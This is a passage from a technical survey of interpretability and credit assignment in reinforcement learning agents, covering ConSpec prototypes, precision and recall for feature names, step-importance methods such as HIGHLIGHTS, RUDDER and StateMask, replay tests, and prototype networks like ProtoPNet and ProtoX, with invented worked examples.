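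A table of properties avoids the blur. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that sorts coloured shapes into four buckets. The agent has to work out the sorting rule from whether the game accepts its moves. For individual features, they summarised the 64 decisions with the highest activation and showed the top four as pictures. One feature was active when the agent put a circle into bucket 1 at the start of an episode. These moves succeeded about half the time, a rate that four pictures are too few to establish. Bucket 1 is right for circles under only one of the two possible rules, so the feature seems to go with a trial move made before the agent can know the rule.

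### What the best matches showed

In the four-key task, each prototype matched the retrieval of a different key. Sun and colleagues published pictures of the four best-matching states for each of the four prototypes. The keys' positions varied between episodes, so the prototypes do not simply match one position in the grid.

For OrangeTree, Sun and colleagues collected successful episodes and published pictures of the states that best matched one prototype in eight of them. In each picture, the agent has picked up a flat object. The objects include boxes and tables in several colours. They conclude that the prototype responds to flatness and ignores type and colour. The pictures support the claim about colour well, but the claim about flatness goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a prototype that matched boxes and tables but no other flat objects would have produced the same eight pictures.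 Giving the agent a flat object of a new shape could test this.

### The event and what follows it

The pictures from the four-key task show the agent outside the room with the key already gone, so the prototype matches evidence that the pickup has happened. The best-matching step can come several steps after the pickup, and even longer after the agent decided to go for the key.

This is what one would expect from the training. A picture of the agent one step away from the key looks the same whether the agent then takes the key or turns away, so it can occur in failures as well as successes. Pictures from after the pickup distinguish successes from failures much better. The match score also depends only on the state, not the action, so no prototype in ConSpec can directly match the act of choosing.

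The delay hardly matters to the agent. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus that arrives five steps late is still worth 95 per cent of its full value at the moment of the pickup. The delay matters more to a researcher who wants to know when the episode was decided, because they might study the doorway instead of the steps before it.

Rogers and colleagues had the same problem. The activation of their failure feature rose sharply and then stayed high while the robot stood almost still near its target, so it peaked when the robot was already stuck. They therefore searched each episode for the strongest sustained rise. In the three moka-pot failures where the feature was most active, the rise came as the robot reached the middle pot and stayed in contact with it without moving it onto the stove.

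Looking for the largest rise in the match score, instead of the highest score, also works for prototypes. Suppose the scores around a pickup are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. The highest score is at the fifth step, but the largest rise is at the third, and the third picture is the better place to start looking. ConSpec's potential-based reward already rewards increases in the score from one step to the next. However, even the largest rise can come only once something in the picture has changed.

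Ahmed and colleagues use two kinds of label to deal with the problem. A state concept describes how things are, such as "the bowl is grasped", and a decision concept describes what the policy is about to do, such as "the gripper closes next". They found features of both kinds, and the feature for closing the gripper peaks as the gripper reaches the bowl. Nobody seems to have done this for ConSpec. It would involve labelling each step of a recorded episode for both "the agent has the key" and "the agent takes the key on its next move", then counting which label matches the high scores more often.

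### New colours and a new room

Training raises each prototype's best match in successful episodes, and the original pictures show these best matches. If the pictures came from the training episodes, their quality would partly reflect how well training had fitted those episodes. The tests with changed appearances rule this out by using an object or a room that never occurred in training.

The best matches still showed the agent picking up flat objects when the objects were black and when the room was recoloured, with no change to the prototypes. According to the 2022 version of the paper, the policy needed up to 20 further updates in the recoloured room, compared with the hundreds it takes to learn OrangeTree from scratch.

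The new room is perhaps the harder test for the prototypes, because walls and floor fill much of every picture and both changed at once. The result there is also good evidence that the prototypes had not memorised particular images.

The evidence is limited in other ways. Each test comes with best matches from only four episodes. The pictures for black objects and those for the new room have different prototype labels, so they may come from two prototypes or two training runs. Sun and colleagues also don't report the prototype's score when the agent picks up a black ball. In training, such failures pushed down the scores for round and spiky objects, but the scores may not stay low for colours the encoder wasn't trained on. A prototype that matched the pickup of any black object would give the same four pictures if the agent picked up a flat one in each episode.

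### From pictures to counts

Sun and colleagues present all these results as pictures, with no counts and no independent raters to identify what the pictures show. Every picture whose source they specify comes from a successful episode. A reader can't tell how often the best match shows something else, or how often a failed episode gets a high score.

So few pictures also leave a lot of room for error. Even if someone had picked the eight OrangeTree episodes at random, a prototype whose best match shows a flat object only 69 per cent of the time would get all eight right about once in twenty tries. A prototype with a rate of 47 per cent would get four out of four about as often. The real rates may well be close to 100 per cent, but the pictures alone don't establish that.

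A more basic weakness of looking only at strong matches is that they can't show when a description is too broad, however many pictures are examined. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit in an image network that is active for two dogs and a cat, and inactive for a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Both "pet" and "animal" describe all three active pictures, and only the inactive pictures show that "animal" is wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a unit, by deliberately making correct descriptions too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both checks, and the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the description was not among them.

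Precision and recall together would do better. *Precision* is the share of a prototype's matches in which the named event happened, and *recall* is the share of those events that the prototype matches. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the description as a prediction of the activation. Calculating either one requires an independent record of the events, which the simulator can supply in a grid world.

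In an invented example, 100 episodes are held out from training, including both successes and failures. The agent takes the first key in 60 of them. A prototype's best match exceeds 0.6 in 50 episodes, and the agent takes the key in 45 of those. As a marker of taking the first key, the prototype has a precision of 45/50 = 0.90 and a recall of 45/60 = 0.75. The table compares three possible names for this prototype and includes the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which combines precision ($P$) and recall ($R$).

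| Name for the event | Episodes with the event | Of these, matched | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent took the first key | 60 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| The agent left the first room | 100 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| The agent took the first key from the top row | 20 | 20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The name "left the first room" is too broad. The agent also left the room in 50 episodes where the prototype stayed below the cut-off, which lowers the name's recall. In a display of only the matching states, it would still look like the best of the three names, because it fits every match. The name about the top row is too narrow, so its precision is low.

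The unit counted here is an episode. Counting single steps would give very different figures, because an agent that takes the first key in the four-key task holds it for most of the 405 steps. A prototype that exceeds the cut-off for four steps in every such episode would have a recall of about 1 per cent by steps and 100 per cent by episodes. Episodes are the more sensible unit for a prototype that should mark one moment, perhaps with the condition that the match falls within a few steps of the event.

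Ahmed and colleagues use this kind of count to decide whether a feature gets a name. Its precision and recall must both reach a minimum, and the name must pass again on new episodes, with a precision of at least 0.9. The feature must also be active often enough in those new episodes, and no single episode may supply more than a set share of the activations. They object that in earlier work a person named each feature from the episodes in which it was active, and nobody tested the name on other episodes. In OpenVLA, their rule kept names for both states and decisions, but no name passed when they applied it to the network's individual neurons.

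Features can have good precision overall and still be wrong in the cases that matter most. When a physical robot had to put a lid on a pot, features for "holding the lid" were briefly active in attempts where the robot never grasped it. This was the main reason automatic reports based on the features confused failures to grasp the lid with failures to place it. A display of successful episodes could not have revealed these errors, because they occurred in failed attempts.

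When no labels exist, researchers can test the description itself. Rogers and colleagues had a model write a description of each feature from some video clips, then used the description to predict the feature's activation in clips it had not seen. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, the average score was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they shuffled the descriptions among the features. One plausible description, of an open gripper approaching a pot it has not yet grasped, scored only 0.42, worse than guessing, even though 29 of that feature's 30 strongest episodes were failures.

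### Whether the set is complete

Correctly naming one prototype doesn't show that the whole set covers the task. Sun and colleagues write that ConSpec's prototypes allow rapid identification of "all the critical steps". The pictures from the four-key task support this for the keys. In OrangeTree, Sun and colleagues describe a prototype for picking up the flat object, but none for climbing onto it or taking the orange. Each task has eight prototypes, and they leave four undescribed in the key task and seven in OrangeTree.

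Some of the remaining prototypes are probably duplicates, because the diversity term is so weak in long episodes. Others may match later signs of success, such as the agent leaving through the last door. The agent's performance can't show whether this is true, because agents could learn the four-key task with only three prototypes and the one-key task with 40.

Image recognition has the same problem, but there it is easier to measure. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) found a case where ProtoPNet had placed six of its ten prototypes on nearly identical wing patterns and missed other parts of the bird. They propose a measure called Coverage, which is the F1 score of the share of prototypes that match some known part and the share of known parts that some prototype matches. In their comparison on 200 bird species, PixPNet was slightly more accurate than ProtoPShare (76.7 against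 74.4 per cent) but had much lower Coverage (0.25 against 0.59). A second measure, Diversity, falls when prototypes overlap or cluster on a few parts.

Coverage can be applied to the four-key task by replacing the bird's parts with the keys, but it penalizes spare prototypes. Suppose three of eight prototypes match the first key, two the second, one the third, none the fourth, and two match no key. Then 6/8 of the prototypes match a key and 3/4 of the keys have a prototype, so Coverage is 0.75. A set with one prototype for each key and four spare ones has shares of 4/8 and 4/4, and its Coverage is only 0.67, although every key has a prototype. ConSpec has spare prototypes by design, so the share of known events that have a prototype is more useful, with duplicates counted separately. A researcher could find duplicates by checking how often the best matches of each pair of prototypes fall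 within three steps of each other.

Duplicates can also make a set less reliable when it is read as a whole. Suppose two prototypes match the same eight pickups of a key, and each also has two false matches, at different moments, giving each a precision of 0.8. Counting a pickup whenever either prototype matches will be right in eight cases out of 12, a precision of 0.67. Tan and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind. They grouped features that each had a precision of at least 0.8 for the choice of a particular bucket. The groups detected every such choice in their test data, but when any feature in a group was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that measuring features in groups can hide redundancy.

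The assumption above that each prototype marks a single moment is doubtful in the Atari games, where ConSpec trained each prototype on the average of its 20 best matches. One perfect score of 1 and 19 scores of zero average 0.05, while 20 scores of 0.6 average 0.6. The training therefore favours situations that last or recur, such as a stretch of play with the ball on one side of the screen, over a single decisive step. The best-matching state alone would be a poor summary of such a prototype, so a researcher would do better to look at all 20 matches.

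## What makes a step in an episode a key event

A prototype can have an accurate name, such as "the agent took the first key", and still mark a step that made no difference to the outcome. Sun and colleagues call the steps they find with prototypes "critical steps" and describe them both as necessary for success and as the differences between successes and failures. These descriptions apply to the same steps in the four-key task, but not in many other tasks.

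### Four senses of "key event"

A step is *necessary* if every possible success contains it. Whether a step is necessary depends only on the task, not on the agent. One success without the step shows that it isn't necessary, but even many successes with it can't prove that it is, because an untried route might skip it.

A step is *discriminating* if it occurs in a larger share of the successes than of the failures ($p > f$ in the notation used earlier for ConSpec's loss). Whether a step is discriminating depends on the set of recorded episodes, and can change as the agent improves.

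A step is *causal* in an episode if the outcome would have been different without it. Li, Lee and Bareinboim want to assign credit by this definition. It is incomplete until it specifies what replaces the step and whether the agent may react to the change.

A step is *critical for choice* if the best action at that step is worth far more than the others. An action's worth is its *Q-value*, the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy.

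ConSpec trains its prototypes to distinguish successful episodes from failed ones. A prototype that perfectly matches an event lowers the success and failure terms of the loss to $1-(p-f)$, whether or not the agent could have succeeded without the event.

### One hundred invented episodes

Suppose an agent has to pull a lever to leave the first room. It then comes to a junction with three one-way exits. The left one leads past a red key, the right one past a blue key, and the middle one past neither. All three end in a waiting room with a locked door, which either key opens. One step after the door opens, a lamp lights. Two steps after that, the agent gets a reward of 10, whatever it does in between. Some versions of the agent also often pause in a corner of the waiting room, which has no effect.

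Out of 100 recorded episodes, 40 are successes and 60 are failures.

| Event | Successes (of 40) | Failures (of 60) | $p-f$ | Necessary? | Causal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls the lever | 40 | 57 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Takes the red key | 22 | 3 | 0.50 | No | Depends on the test |
| Takes either key | 40 | 6 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| Pauses in the corner | 36 | 12 | 0.70 | No | No |
| Opens the door | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
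| Lamp lights | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | Yes | No |

The lever is necessary for success, but it also appears in nearly every failed episode. A prototype that matched it perfectly would still have a loss of 0.95, barely better than a prototype that matched nothing. ConSpec would probably not learn a prototype for the lever, so a researcher who read the prototypes as a list of necessary steps would miss it.

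Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, ran into a similar problem in a simulated online shop. They used a general-purpose model to estimate the probability that each step of a finished episode made progress. An agent can succeed in the shop only by selecting a product's options and buying it, but an untrained agent usually picks the wrong options and buys the wrong product. Selecting options and buying therefore scored below average, while searching and going back scored well above average. Training on these scores would have taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action only with actions of the same kind for the same task, such as purchases with other purchases.

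The pause in the corner is a harmless habit that correlates with success because later versions of the agent both pause more and play better. With $p-f = 0.70$, it distinguishes successes from failures better than taking the red key does. It would also pass ConSpec's test for freezing a prototype's examples, which requires a gap of more than 0.6, while the red key would not. The frozen examples would then preserve the association even after the intrinsic reward had made pauses common in failures too.

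A single prototype can cover two alternative routes. The agent must take one of the two keys, though neither is necessary by itself. A prototype that matches both keys has a loss of 0.10, compared with 0.50 for one that matches only the red key. Training therefore favours the broader prototype, provided that the encoder can map both keys to similar vectors, as it did with boxes and tables in OrangeTree.

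Whether picking up the red key counts as a cause of success depends on the test. If a researcher replays the recorded actions from the 22 successful red-key episodes without the pickup, all 22 fail. If the researcher instead blocks the left exit and lets the agent choose its actions again, the agent might take the blue key and succeed in 20 of the 22 episodes.

The door and the lamp have the same counts, so both allow a loss of 0. The lamp is necessary in the sense defined above, since no success can occur without it lighting. But the agent would still get its reward if someone unscrewed the bulb. No method that uses only how often events occur in successes and failures can distinguish the lamp from the door. Distinguishing them requires either the order of events or an experiment.

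### Steps where the choice matters most

HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, selects short clips that summarise an agent's behaviour. It defines the importance of a state $s$ as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

*From Actions to Words* (2025) describes the algorithm as keeping a fixed number of the most important states from simulated episodes. When a new state is more important than the least important one in the collection, the algorithm replaces that one. It includes each state's neighbouring steps, so that a viewer sees a short scene. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares a new state with the most similar one in the collection, which keeps the collection from filling up with near-copies.

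Suppose the left exit at the junction is worth 9.0, the right exit 8.8 and the middle exit 0.5. The importance is 8.5, so HIGHLIGHTS would probably show this state. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses a later version of the measure, the difference in value between the best and *second-best* actions, which is only 0.2 here. This version is closer to the definition of "critical for choice" above. By this measure, the choice between the two keys hardly matters, although taking one is necessary.

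A step can be necessary even if the choice of action matters little at the moment the agent takes it. If pulling the lever is worth 8.0 and the agent has plenty of time, wasting one step first reduces that value by about 1 per cent, or 0.08, with a discount factor of 0.99. On the last step when pulling the lever can still lead to success, the difference between pulling it and wasting the step is the full 8.0. The corner and the lamp correctly have low importance at any time.

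A high importance can also mark an obvious choice. In a small version of Pac-Man, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the measure picked out states with food right beside Pac-Man, because eating the food and moving away have very different values. Few people would need guidance in those states. HIGHLIGHTS is still useful for judging an agent. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the original user study, in which people watched summaries of three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training. HIGHLIGHTS summaries were more helpful than those from other methods for judging which agents were better.

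The measure could show whether the agent had a consequential choice shortly before the state that best matches a prototype. The researcher would need to check several earlier steps, because ConSpec's matches tend to come after the event. The Q-values are usually the agent's own estimates, so if the agent wrongly estimates that the blue key is useless, the choice between the keys would look critical. PPO doesn't estimate a value for each action, but a researcher with a simulator can try each action for one step and use PPO's estimate of the next state's value.

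### Methods that predict the return

Synthetic Returns and RUDDER were designed to speed up learning, and both look for steps that help to predict reward. The Synthetic Returns network of Raposo and colleagues predicts the reward at each step $t$ as

$$\hat r_t = b(s_t) + g(s_t)\sum_{k<t} c(s_k)$$

Here $b$ is the part that the current state predicts by itself, and $c(s_k)$ is the contribution of an earlier state. The gate $g$, between 0 and 1, controls how much earlier states count in the current state. After training, the agent gets $c(s_t)$ as an extra reward when it reaches $s_t$, without waiting for the outcome.

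In a key-to-door task with apples, $c$ spiked when the agent picked up the key and stayed close to zero afterwards. The method's best-known result in 2021 was on the Atari game Skiing, which penalizes missed gates only at the end. The agent reached human performance in about 25 times fewer steps than the best earlier agent, although results varied a lot between training runs.

Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that when several states predict the same reward, nothing determines which one gets the credit. In the invented game, contributions of 10 from the open door and 0 from the lamp would predict the final reward perfectly, as would the reverse or 5 from each. A spike near a prototype's match would therefore add little to what the prototype already shows, because both rest on the same kind of association.

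*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) uses the order of events. It trains a recurrent network to predict, at every step, the total reward of the episode from the states and actions so far. A step's credit is the change in the prediction. To illustrate this with the invented episodes, assume that 3 of the 12 failures with a pause also had a key. The table gives the chance of success that an ideal predictor would output, before multiplying by the reward of 10.

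| Latest event | Predicted success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the episode | 40/100 = 0.40 | |
| Pulls the lever | 40/97 = 0.41 | +0.01 |
| Takes a key | 40/46 = 0.87 | +0.46 |
| Pauses in the corner | 36/39 = 0.92 | +0.05 |
| Opens the door | 40/40 = 1.00 | +0.08 |
| Lamp lights | 40/40 = 1.00 | 0.00 |

The lamp gets no credit because success was already certain when it lit. The lever gets almost none. The habit gets a little, but much less than its $p-f$ of 0.70 would suggest, because most of its association with success comes from the key. These figures also depend on the policy. If a better agent took a key in 95 per cent of episodes and then always succeeded, the prediction would already be close to 0.95 at the junction, and the pickup would get a credit of only about 0.05.

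Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that redistributing the reward in this way leaves the best policy unchanged. In their tests on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than temporal-difference methods, and it also improved PPO's scores on Atari games. They also describe "explaining away", a problem in which a later state carries all the information about the outcome, so the credit goes to that state instead of the action that caused it. A network that predicts the reward only from the complete episode could rely on the lamp alone, which is one reason to prefer changes in step-by-step predictions.

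Comparing a prototype's match with these changes would be a quick first check. If the predicted return had stopped changing before the match, as with the lamp, the researcher should look earlier in the episode.

### From importance scores to interventions

Guo, Wu, Khan and Xing published EDGE in 2021 to explain agents that have already been trained. It fits a statistical model that predicts an episode's final reward and gives every time step an importance weight. The researchers used these weights to find weaknesses in agents that play Atari games or control simulated bodies, and to repair some of the agents' errors. EDGE only observes recorded episodes, so a high weight shows only that a step helps predict the outcome.

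StateMask, by Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), trains a second network to replace as many of the agent's actions as possible with random ones while keeping the total reward close to its original level. The steps where it keeps the agent's action are the important ones. Cheng and colleagues found that the resulting explanations were more faithful to the agent than those of earlier methods.

In the invented game, StateMask should replace actions freely in the corner and after the lamp has lit. It should keep the agent's action at the junction, since a random exit misses both keys one time in three. This is much closer to the causal sense, but it applies to the agent's actions, not to what the agent sees. It would also tend to miss the lever if the agent had time to try again, because one random action there would do very little harm.

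### Removing steps and replaying the episode

The most direct way to test whether a step is a key event is to remove it from a successful episode and run the rest again. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models that play ALFWorld, a household simulation in which the agent types commands and reads descriptions of what happens.

In one of their examples, the agent has to put a clean knife on a side table and succeeds in ten steps:

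| Steps | What the agent does | Result of the replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Goes to drawer 1 and opens it; it is empty | Redundant |
| 2–3 | Goes to drawer 2 and opens it; it holds a spoon | Redundant |
| 4–5 | Goes to the countertop and takes the knife | Necessary |
| 6–7 | Goes to the sink and cleans the knife | Necessary |
| 8–9 | Goes to the side table and puts the knife there | Necessary |

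When Wen and colleagues remove a step, some later commands may become impossible. For example, the agent can't open drawer 1 without first going to it. They also leave these dependent steps out of the replay, and if the task still succeeds, they label all the omitted steps redundant. When they remove the cleaning step, the later commands all still work, but the task fails because the knife is dirty. The test therefore has to check the final result as well as whether each command works.

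Wen and colleagues use "necessary" in a narrower sense than the one defined above. Their replay repeats recorded commands, so the agent cannot look for another knife or sink, and the result shows only that a step was causal for this particular sequence of actions. They also point out that failure after removing a step does not prove that the step is necessary. Suppose the agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns and takes some clothes. Removing only the return makes the task fail, but the return is needed only because the agent made an unnecessary trip to the bathroom.

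The procedure handles this case by going through the steps in order and leaving out those it has already found redundant. It removes the bathroom trip first, which makes the return redundant too. The order can also make the result arbitrary. If an agent picked up two interchangeable keys, the procedure would mark the first as redundant, because the second still opens the door, and then mark the second as necessary.

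The redundant drawers show another limit. The agent didn't know where the knife was, so looking in the drawers may have been sensible. The replay goes straight to the countertop because the recording already shows where the knife is. For the same reason, Wen and colleagues count all steps that only gather information, such as examining an object, as necessary without testing them.

The replays only repeat commands, so they need no calls to the language model. In ALFWorld they took about 61 seconds per round of training, compared with 117 seconds for generating the episodes. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the full method succeeded in 92.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best competing method. Most of the gain seems to come from retraining on shortened and corrected episodes, because removing that part lowered performance more than removing the credit for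 individual steps.

### How to test a prototype's match

ConSpec's pictures don't show whether success depends on the pickup just before each best match. A researcher could test this by replaying successful episodes, preventing that pickup and checking whether the agent still succeeds. Nobody appears to have done this with ConSpec's prototypes.

Deleting a move would not work well in a grid world. An ALFWorld command such as "go to sink 1" names its destination and works from anywhere, but the result of "move left" depends on where the agent stands, so one missing move would send the agent off course for the rest of the episode. Editing the hidden state would be cleaner. The researcher could put the key back in its place at the moment of the match, without moving the agent, and continue the episode in two ways. Repeating the recorded actions would test whether they needed the key, and letting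 the agent act freely would test whether it could recover. The corresponding test for a prototype that matched the lamp in the invented game would be to switch the lamp off.

An exact replay requires an environment that responds the same way each time. If apples appear at random or an opponent reacts, the researcher has to compare success rates over many runs. For example, if the agent succeeds in 40 of 50 runs with the key and 25 of 50 without it, the difference is 30 percentage points with a standard error of about 9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Even this may not be possible with a physical robot, because nobody can restore the scene exactly and some mistakes cause damage.

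Failed episodes are harder to test because removing a step rarely turns a failure into a success, so someone has to supply a better action. In *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads its own failed attempt, chooses the turn where things first went wrong, and starts again from there with written advice. If the new attempt succeeds, the chosen turn may have been decisive, but the advice may also have helped with later turns. Restarting at the same turn without advice, and at other turns with it, would help separate these explanations.

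### Asking a judge

When replay isn't possible, a language model can read and assess the episode. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to list its own errors after each episode, with the step and an exact quotation for each. The method, FAULT, discards errors whose quotations do not appear at the cited step. It then estimates how harmful each type of error is by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, and spreads a penalty over the steps where the errors occurred. These estimates are therefore discriminating in the sense used here, and an error that merely tends to accompany failure can get a high one.

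To check where the penalties fall, Zhu and colleagues asked a separate language model to identify the decisive error in each of 300 failed ALFWorld episodes, defined as the earliest step whose correction would most likely have turned the failure into a success. FAULT's most heavily penalised step exactly matched the model's choice in 82 episodes, or 27 per cent. GiGPO, a method that compares attempts passing through the same state, matched it in 21.

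This is a clear improvement, but the judge gives only an opinion on a causal question. Zhu and colleagues do not report correcting the chosen step and running the episode again. A high rate of agreement could also mean that two language models rate the same kinds of mistake as plausible. Fan and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their scores. The model is given the episode's outcome before it scores the steps, so its scores are not independent of that outcome.

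A judge could add most to prototypes when an episode fails. A ConSpec prototype marks something that happened, but in many failures the decisive event is an omission, such as leaving the first room without the key. No state matches the prototype well, so the pictures don't show when the agent lost its chance. A judge could suggest the moment, and a researcher could then restart the simulator just before it and make the agent take the key.

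### When the decisive act leaves no trace

All these methods need some record of the event, which an agent's observations may not contain. In the "hidden gifts" task of Malenfant and Richards, agents share one key and must drop it for each other. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, so it can see another agent drop the key only if they are close enough. An agent that finds the key on the floor usually can't know whether any agent has held it before.

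Suppose agent B finds the key in two episodes. In the first, agent A has already used the key and left it there, while in the second, A has never touched it. If the nine cells around B look the same, every prototype gives the two states the same match score, because the score depends only on what B observes. Adding memory to B's encoder would not help if B had also seen the same things up to that point in both episodes. A prototype trained on B's observations might come to represent B opening its own door, and a researcher would then see B's contribution clearly but find no sign of A's.

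Even A's own observations may not clearly show that it gave the key away. In the basic task, every algorithm that Malenfant and Richards tested earned the group reward less often than an agent acting at random. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not solve the problem. When each agent also received its own last action, ordinary policy-gradient agents learned to earn the group reward much more often than chance, though their success rate swung widely, while the other algorithms still failed. A prototype could therefore mark the drop if it were trained on A's observations together with A's last action, or on the hidden state of the whole game.

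## Prototypes that explain an agent's choice of action

Researchers use action prototypes to explain why an agent took a particular action in a particular state, such as turning left, because event prototypes can't explain this. The idea comes from image recognition, where a network can classify a picture by comparing it with learned examples and then show those examples as the reason for its answer.

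### Recognising a bird by its parts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet and trained it on photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes for each species. An encoder turns each photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 vectors, one for each patch of the picture. ProtoPNet compares every patch with every prototype and keeps only the best match for each prototype, much as ConSpec keeps only the best-matching step of an episode. It uses distance instead of cosine similarity, and turns a distance $d$ into a similarity with the formula

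$$\text{sim} = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Leaving $\varepsilon$ out, a squared distance of 0.25 gives a similarity of 1.6, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6.

ProtoPNet then multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, a prototype for that species' head scored 3.954, and one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. With these weights, the two prototypes would contribute 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 to the clay-coloured sparrow's total and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53 to the Brewer's sparrow's.

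Training penalizes wrong answers. It also pulls some patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species and pushes all the photograph's patches away from the prototypes of other species. A step called *projection* then replaces each prototype with the encoding of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so each prototype can be shown as a picture. Chen and colleagues proved that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, the score for the correct species can fall by only a limited amount.

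"This Looks Like That", the paper that introduced ProtoPNet, contrasts it with methods that explain a finished network from the outside. ProtoPNet calculates its answer from the similarities between parts of the image and learned prototypes, so the explanation can't differ from what the network did. Methods that apply prototypes to agents keep this advantage to varying degrees.

### From outcomes to actions

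ConSpec learns from one label per episode, while action prototypes learn from one label per step, which is the action the agent chose. A researcher can therefore train action prototypes on an agent that has never succeeded, but the training doesn't indicate whether an action helped.

Researchers use an event prototype to find what happened in the successes but not in the failures. They use an action prototype to find which familiar situation a state resembles and what the agent usually does there. In the invented game, an action prototype could represent pulling the lever, which ConSpec would probably miss.

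The pictures would also come from different moments. In a key-and-door world with a separate action for picking up the key, the prototype for that action would match states in which the agent has reached the key but not yet picked it up, because that is when the agent makes the choice. ConSpec's prototype for the same key matches states in which the key is already gone.

### How ProtoX works

Ragodos, Lin and colleagues (2022) present ProtoX as the first method to explain a reinforcement learning agent's actions with prototypes. They record 30,000 states, each a short stack of consecutive frames, along with the action the agent chose in each state. They then train ProtoX, a separate network, to predict those actions. Training requires only this recording, not the agent's network or the game.

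ProtoX first needs an encoder that puts similar-looking states close together. Its training uses groups of four states. For a state $s$, the positive partner $s^+$ occurs within a few steps of it in the same episode and has the same action. One negative, $s^-$, is also nearby in time but has a different action, and another, $s^{--}$, comes from further away. With $D$ for the squared distance between two encodings, the loss is

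$$L = \max\big(D(s,s^+) - D(s,s^-) + m_1,\,0\big) + \max\big(D(s,s^+) - D(s^-,s^{--}) + m_2,\,0\big)$$

The first term is zero once $s$ is closer to its partner than to the nearby negative by at least the margin $m_1$. The second term pushes the two negatives apart. If the squared distances are $D(s,s^+)=1$, $D(s,s^-)=3$ and $D(s^-,s^{--})=1.5$, and both margins are 1, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.5. A further loss trains the encoder to keep enough information to reconstruct the frames. Ragodos and colleagues then freeze the encoder.

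In Super Mario Bros., the 30 states closest to one in which Mario jumps over a hole all showed him jumping over a hole. Mario also jumps over pipes, and an explanation should be able to group the two kinds of jump. Ragodos and colleagues therefore add a trainable linear layer, $A$, after the encoder and penalize the size of $A^\top A - I$. If that quantity were zero, the layer would be an *isometry*, which leaves all distances unchanged. The penalty keeps the layer close to an isometry, so it can move some states together while largely preserving the encoder's distances. After this layer, the 30 closest states included jumps over a green pipe. The change must come from the small departures from isometry, because an exact isometry would have returned the same 30 states.

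ProtoX then compares the resulting vector with a set of prototypes for each action. The similarity at distance $d$ is $e^{-0.05\,d}$, which is 1 at distance 0 and 0.61 at distance 10. For each action, ProtoX multiplies every similarity by a learned weight and adds up the results. The total is the *evidence* for the action, and ProtoX predicts the action with the most evidence.

The table gives an invented example with three prototypes and two actions, for a state in which Mario runs towards a pipe.

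| Prototype | Distance | Similarity | Weight for jumping | Contribution | Weight for running | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe ahead | 4 | 0.82 | 10 | 8.2 | −5 | −4.1 |
| Hole ahead | 20 | 0.37 | 10 | 3.7 | −3 | −1.1 |
| Open ground | 30 | 0.22 | −4 | −0.9 | 10 | 2.2 |
| Evidence | | | | 11.0 | | −3.0 |

ProtoX predicts a jump mainly because the scene resembles the pipe prototype. In a real example from Ragodos and colleagues, where Mario also stands in front of a pipe, the evidence for jumping right was 27.8. The supporting prototypes showed a pipe, a hole and a brick with a question mark.

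The most similar prototype may not contribute most to the chosen action. If the open-ground prototype had a weight of 80 for running instead of 10, the evidence for running would exceed 12 and ProtoX would predict running, even though the pipe prototype would still be the most similar. An explanation should therefore rank the pictures by their contribution to the action, not by similarity alone.

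### Projection and merging

The training loss for ProtoX rewards correct predictions and includes the pull and push terms from ProtoPNet, with actions in place of bird species. Every 25 passes through the data, a projection step sets each prototype to the encoding of the nearest recorded state. Another loss term keeps every prototype close to at least one recorded state, so that projection changes the predictions less.

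After training, many prototypes correspond to the same state. Ragodos and colleagues merge these duplicates into one prototype and add their weights. Merging exact duplicates leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, three copies with weights of 4, 3 and 2 and a similarity of 0.5 contribute 4.5 in total, the same as one prototype with a weight of 9. On the first level of Super Mario Bros. (1-1), merging reduced 350 prototypes to 17.

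This large reduction makes the explanations much easier to read, but it removes only exact duplicates. Two prototypes on neighbouring frames of the same jump would both remain, and Ragodos and colleagues acknowledge that ProtoX may still learn similar and redundant prototypes.

### How often ProtoX agrees with the agent

Ragodos and colleagues tested ProtoX on the video games Pong and Seaquest and on two levels of Super Mario Bros., each with a near-perfect agent trained by PPO. They measured *fidelity*, the share of states in which ProtoX predicts the action the agent chose. For comparison, they trained a ResNet, a standard image network without prototypes, to imitate the same agents.

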